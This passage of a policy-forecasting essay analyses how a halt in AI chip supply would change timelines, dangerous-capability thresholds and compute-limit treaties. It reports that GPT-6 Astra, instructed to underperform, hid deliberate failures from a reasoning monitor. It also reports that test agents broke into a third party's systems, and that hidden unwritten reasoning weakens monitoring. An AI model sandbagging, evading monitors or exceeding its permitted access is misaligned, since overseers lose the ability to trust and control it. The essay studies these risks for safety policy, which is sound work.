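- Fewer experiments slow software research by a factor of 10^λ.
- By the time the company reaches any given capability, its software has to be 10/N times as efficient as it would have been without the cut, to make up for the missing hardware. Further improvements are then harder to find, by a factor of (10/N)^β.
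- Multiplying the two factors gives N = 10^λ × (10/N)^β, so N = 10^((λ + β) / (1 + β)).

With a λ of 0.4, N is 4 if β is 0.5 and 5 if β is 1. The full simulation gives a higher median, partly because experiment compute becomes the main constraint once AI supplies most of the labour. It may still understate the slowdown because it treats training as one continuous run. If a new design forced developers to start again, a company with a tenth of the chips would lose much more time.

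The medium-horizon example gives a similar result. If only a tenth of the world's chips remained and research slowed 2.5-fold, the fastest training run would finish after 29 years instead of 6.7, about 4.4 times as long.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added an explicit simulation of the training run to its model, for much the same reason. The change lowers the model's probability of very fast progress after the Automated Coder, and the group says the model can now also predict the effect of policies that reduce compute.

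### Which input matters most

The base case uses the medium-horizon requirement, a 100-day run on all the world's chips, software progress that starts at 3× a year, and a β of 0.5. With these assumptions, the crossing comes after 16 years. The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Change | Years to the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown in software | β = 0, or β = 1 | 4.2, or 90 |
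| Software rate at the halt | 10× a year, or 2× | 3.6, or 68 |
| Requirement | Ten times lower, or ten times higher | 3.9, or 56 |
| Who trains | One large site | 115 |
| Run length | Best length instead of 100 days | 6.7 |
| Chip count | 1.5 times higher, or 1.5 times lower | 13, or 20 |

In the software-rate row, β also changes, because faster past progress with the same growth in effort implies a smaller β.

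The rate of software progress affects the answer most, and by more than the table shows, because it is also used to adjust Cotra's 2020 requirement for 2026 methods. If software had improved 10× a year since 2020, the medium-horizon requirement would now be 3×10^28 FLOP, less than a tenth of the world ceiling. At 2× a year, it would still be 4.7×10^32 FLOP, nearly 1,200 times the ceiling. Better chip counts would change the answer little by comparison. For an analyst with limited time, the software rate is the first thing to work on, followed by who could pool the chips.

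Software is also important in METR's simpler model, which has eight parameters and a median date of late 2032 for the automation of 99% of AI research. A higher β delays that date, as does slower automation for a given gain in capability, while the other parameters have modest effects. The relative importance of labour and compute has little effect because both grow quickly in the model, with compute growing 2.6× a year until 2029. A halt would end the growth in compute, and the importance of labour would then largely determine whether automated researchers could sustain progress.

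Evaluators could detect a wrong value of β within a few years of a halt if their measurements were precise enough. With a starting rate of 3×, the compute needed for a fixed level of capability should fall 3× in the second year if β is 0, 1.8× if it is 0.5 and 1.5× if it is 1. Present methods are too noisy to tell these rates apart, since published ranges for the annual rate run from 1.5× to 64×. Evaluators could get more precise measurements by training the same set of small models with each year's methods and comparing the results, though this would miss methods that help only at large scale.

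Evidence that the compute requirement is too high might appear even before a halt. The time-horizon estimate is that a one-month horizon takes about 9×10^27 FLOP with 2026 methods. If a developer reached that horizon next year with only 10^27 FLOP, either methods would have become nine times as efficient in a year or the estimate was too high. A requirement that is too low would take longer to notice. Models might reach a one-year horizon in software while most of science and the economy stayed as they were, which would mean that forecasters had chosen too easy a target.

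One such surprise has already occurred with the AI Futures Model. Lifland and colleagues calculate that METR's findings imply AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold at Anthropic. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their forecasts had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 below 4%. They considered several explanations, including that the model's parameters or structure need changing, but didn't settle on one. The freeze runs used an older version of the same model, so their nine-year delay may be too long for reasons besides the outdated starting point.

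## Checking dangerous capabilities that need less compute than transformative AI

A halt in chip supply could keep transformative AI out of reach for years and still leave enough chips to train models that help people build biological weapons or break into well-protected computers. Each of these abilities has its own compute requirement, usually much lower than that of transformative AI. Companies have already released models with some of these abilities, so there is no need to estimate whether the remaining chips could produce them.

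### The thresholds and where they stand

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, automated research, and misaligned AI (AI with goals its developers did not intend). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025) sets "critical capability levels" for areas including weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, and AI research, with lower alert thresholds as an early warning.

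| Threshold | What the model can do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training make and use them | Not ruled out since May 2025, so protections are in force |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Help a novice create a known, severe threat | Treated as reached, as a precaution |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or do all the engineering unaided | Not reached by GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) |
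| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems unaided, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a stated goal | Reached in September 2026 |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement, High | Help every researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Reached in November 2026 |
| Google, AI research, critical levels | Automate AI research or greatly accelerate it | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) |

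Cyberattack is the clearest case. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber capability in February 2026. In August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that GPT-6 Astra has Critical capability.

In the tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard tools, and supervised it without offering any ideas. After 29 hours, it had found previously unknown flaws in a copy of a web browser that lacked some protections and turned them into a working attack. Adapting the attack to the browser's official release took another 12 hours. The model also took control of an operating system within 12 hours.

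However, the security company Irregular saw the model make no successful attack on fully hardened targets, and the model solved none of the seven hardest challenges in one of Irregular's test suites. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that the model's successor solved a test that the UK's AI Security Institute had expected to remain unsolved for much longer.

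The evidence in biology is weaker. GPT-6 Astra exceeded OpenAI's reference scores on three of four tests for the High level, including one on fixing failed virology experiments, where it scored 56% compared with about 31% for an expert at the 80th percentile. OpenAI says that studies of people working in real laboratories could still change its conclusion. The model did not exceed the reference score on any of the four tests for the Critical level, and SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes in the next model and no distinct jump in ability. To meet Anthropic's higher threshold, an AI would have to be able to replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a new weapon.

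A finding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is less certain than a finding that it has one, because a model can score below its true ability. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to fail questions about dangerous knowledge on purpose and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate failures, whereas it had caught nearly all of them with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. There is no sign that Astra deliberately underperformed in the real tests, but OpenAI concluded that it would probably not reliably catch a model that did.

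GPT-6 Astra was below OpenAI's High level for AI research in early September. GPT-6.2 Astra reached that level eleven weeks later, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI estimates that AI agents do three days of work for every day of work its human researchers do, as reported in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026). That is still well short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires fully automated AI research.

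Anthropic's threshold for automated research is also high. A model reaches it if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one. If training compute and software efficiency each grow 3× in a normal year, effective compute grows 9×, and a year of doubled progress would raise it 81×.

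METR's uncertain estimate of a doubling at Anthropic is close to that line, if automation rather than more chips is the main cause. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the company's February 2026 report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. After a halt, the doubling test would give poor warning, because a company could automate all its research without triggering it. Compute growth would have stopped, so software alone would have to improve 81× a year to meet the test.

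A halt in chip supply would come too late to prevent capabilities that models already have. If training GPT-6 Astra took about 10^27 FLOP, Colossus 2 could repeat the run in ten days. For thresholds that no model has reached, developers could still scale up training about tenfold at a single site, even without improvements in software.

### When safety depends on limited ability

According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers three threats: misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. In October METR published a review of the misalignment section, in which Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment, as of July, as low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of safeguards and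 alignment training.

METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The argument that models are too limited to be dangerous stops holding as they become more capable, which can happen without new hardware. In the middle case from the earlier calculations, software efficiency rises 4.4-fold in the two years after a halt. If a developer also uses a whole site for one run, training compute rises tenfold, from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP, and effective compute rises 44-fold. Based on the two slopes estimated earlier, the length of task a model can complete would then grow 6- to 10-fold, from 40 hours to between one and a half and two and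 a half working months. A model that can work alone for that long has far more opportunity to do unnoticed damage.

Under Anthropic's policy, developers can rely on a simple argument based on a model's limited capability while the risk is merely plausible. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, they should add other evidence, such as monitoring and tests of whether the model tends to deceive. A halt in chip supply would give developers more time to gather that evidence, but they would still need it.

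The evidence may also get harder to collect, because a monitor learns less from reading a model's reasoning if the model can work out more without writing it down. The UK's AI Security Institute tested how hard a maths problem models can solve without writing out any reasoning. GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with less than four minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol, although the institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training. A freeze would not remove this ability, because it depends on the trained model.

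### Training takes many chips and running takes few

A frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but Barnett points out that a single cluster of a few chips can then run it. The best open-weight models are about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 13 of them could hold such a model, and two standard servers contain 16. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* gives a mid-2025 price of about $30,000 a chip, so those 16 would cost roughly half a million dollars. A criminal group could afford that or rent the chips for a few days.

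The size of the world's chip stock therefore places no useful limit on harm that requires only a few copies of a model. Someone who wants help with a pathogen needs one copy, and OpenAI's browser test used at most 64 agents in parallel. This kind of harm is limited by who can get a capable model and whether its safeguards work.

Getting rid of a dangerous model is also very difficult. Training spreads copies of it across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Even if the developer deletes every copy, Barnett considers it an unsolved problem to prove this to a rival state.

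Automating AI research needs more copies, though still not many. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* estimates that hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to improve AI methods. Suppose a company ran ten AI researchers for each of 2,000 such people, and each needed 10^15 FLOP/s, the central estimate for a human brain. At 40% utilisation, the 20,000 AI researchers would need 25,000 H100e, less than half a per cent of the fleet OpenAI may have by now. Their experiments would need more compute than the AI researchers themselves.

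Taking over a large share of the world's work is different, because it requires an enormous number of copies. With the same assumptions, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 could run

20×10^6 × 2×10^15 × 0.4 / 10^15 = 16 million

human-equivalents. Counting only the 12 to 16 million chips that Epoch AI thinks were already running gives 10 to 13 million. About 3.6 billion people work, so even 16 million is less than one AI for every 200 workers.

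That comparison underestimates AI in one respect, because an AI can work all 168 hours of the week and a person works about 40. Adjusted for hours, the 53 million H100e estimated for the end of 2026 could do the work of about 180 million people, or 5% of the workforce. One of Karnofsky's tests for transformative AI was the ability to do the tasks that account for more than half of world wages. If that means doing the work of half of all workers, the chips fall short by a factor of ten. If better software reduced the compute needed to run AI as fast as the compute needed to train it, the gap would close in about two years at a constant 3× a year, or about four with the slowdown in the middle case.

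The estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain affects the result far more than the number of chips does. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s changes the result by a factor of 100 in either direction. Judging by current models, the figure would be much lower. A language model does about two FLOP per active parameter for each token, so one with 100 billion active parameters (an illustrative size) needs 2×10^11 FLOP per token. Producing text at the speed of human thought, about five tokens a second, takes 10^12 FLOP/s, a thousandth of the brain estimate. Chips that generate text are idle much of the time while data arrives from memory, but even at 4% utilisation the stock of chips could run four billion copies, more than the number of workers in the world.

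Those copies could not do most people's jobs. Current models also write far more tokens than a person would think in words, and future models may need to be much larger. But the number of chips clearly limits economic transformation only if AI able to do the jobs needs about as much compute to run as the brain estimate implies. If it needs as little as current language models, 53 million H100e are more than enough, and the training requirement is the only barrier left under a freeze.

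### Why plans for a deliberate halt go beyond chip production

People who propose deliberately stopping AI development do not rely on a frozen stock of chips to achieve it. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* treats AI progress as the product of better chips, larger and longer training runs, and better algorithms, and proposes controls on all three. Ending chip production would directly affect only the first.

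The most detailed plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at MIRI published in 2025. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 FLOP, and further training of existing models that uses more than 10^23 FLOP. States would move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips into data centres that other states can monitor. They would also prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify.

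The limit of 10^24 FLOP is 10,000 times lower than what one large site could do in 100 days, and about a thousand times lower than informal estimates for today's largest models. A freeze alone would still let anyone with enough chips train models anywhere in that range. The limit on clusters supports the limit on training, because 16 H100e at 40% utilisation would take about two and a half years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

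Barnett builds on this plan and argues that no fixed limit lasts if methods keep improving. He identifies two problems:

- Developers could train dangerous models legally, below the limit. To match a model that now takes 10^27 FLOP with only 10^24, methods have to become a thousand times more efficient. That takes 6.3 years at 3× a year and 1.7 years at 60×. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit to prevent it.
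- Small clusters that nobody monitors could eventually train dangerous models too. Sixteen H100e can do 4×10^23 FLOP in a year. At the same two rates, that would be enough to match today's largest models after about seven years or two.

Barnett thinks limits on compute would probably become unworkable if progress continued long enough for a single consumer chip to train a dangerous model. Better ways to train across distant sites would weaken these limits sooner, since a developer could combine many clusters that are each small enough to be legal.

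This is why both plans restrict research. The restrictions depend on there being few people who can advance the frontier. Governments could track those researchers and interview them regularly about their work, and a secret state programme would struggle to recruit them unnoticed. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?* expects that a law against certain experiments and publications would deter almost all of these researchers. It cites the 1975 Asilomar conference, after which biologists voluntarily gave up some experiments they considered too risky.

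There are serious objections. Researchers could move to a country that refuses inspections, and governments that keep inspectors out of military data centres may also keep them out of classified research. The conclusion also depends on how much a few researchers working illegally could achieve, and much of the evidence discussed earlier shows that important discoveries took little compute. If AI can do the research, rules aimed at human researchers lose most of their effect.

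Recent models weaken another part of the plan. Barnett would let people keep using existing AI systems because he assumes they are not catastrophically dangerous, and this would make a halt far cheaper and more popular. But he also wants to restrain systems that could help develop dangerous successors, and OpenAI now rates a public model High for self-improvement and Critical for cyberattack. These ratings don't settle whether such models are dangerous enough to restrain, but if they are, governments would also have to monitor how people run them, even on clusters of a few chips. Barnett doubts that this is feasible.

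### What a delay is worth

Even a temporary halt can be useful. During the delay, software companies can repair the flaws that AI finds, legislators can write rules, and safety researchers can study models that are not yet too dangerous to study. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, hopes for a slowdown. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

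Even short delays have led to better safeguards. In the summer of 2026, agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into a third party's systems, in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident. The company paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve isolation and monitoring, and held back certain larger runs for longer. It also delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra to strengthen the model's safeguards. In a set of attempts to trick it into helping with harmful hacking, the model refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, though some of the improvement came from work that began long before the pause.

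SecureBio's test of GPT-6.2 Astra took less than three weeks. An early version, with the external filters switched off, rarely refused requests for help evading the screening for dangerous DNA orders. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused every such request. SecureBio delivered its final report four days before the release.

A halt in chip supply could also slow the spread of a capability that leading developers already have. With today's methods, matching a model trained with 10^27 FLOP requires about 145,000 H100e running for 100 days. A developer with 5,000 would need 29 times as many. If its chip stock kept growing 2.5× a year and software improved 3× a year, it could match the model in 1.7 years. Without new chips it would need 3.1 years, or eight if software progress slowed as in the middle case. The delay would give defenders more time to prepare for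 a world where many developers have the capability, provided that nobody published or stole the weights of an existing model first.

The main reply is that time helps only if people use it for safety. In both examples above, a company had a specific problem to fix and stopped until it had made progress. A war over Taiwan would not give anyone such a plan. It would cut off the chips when governments were least able to negotiate, and might make them more eager to develop military AI. Companies that could no longer buy chips would also have a strong incentive to work harder on efficient software, which would bring the crossing date closer.

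Companies cannot easily manage these dangers alone. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, because if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful ones would determine how fast AI advances. A halt in chip supply would remove part of that problem by slowing every developer's hardware growth at once, but developers could still compete on software.

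Improvements in methods would also accumulate during a halt. If software became 4.4 times more efficient in two years and chip production then resumed, developers could immediately apply the better methods to a growing stock of chips, which would undo some of the delay. A halt would also hinder one safeguard. Barnett wants the next generation of chips to report their location and resist tampering, but those chips would not be made during a halt, so inspectors would have to check the old ones in person.

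How much this matters depends on how long the delay lasts. A few weeks are enough to test and repair one model's safeguards. Verifying a treaty would take much longer, because the tools for telling what a chip is doing are still prototypes and would have to withstand attack by a state. In the medium-horizon example, a halt at the end of 2026 gains roughly four to 14 years, which could be enough. If AI researchers sustain fast software progress, the halt may gain only months, and governments that had not prepared would have little time to act.
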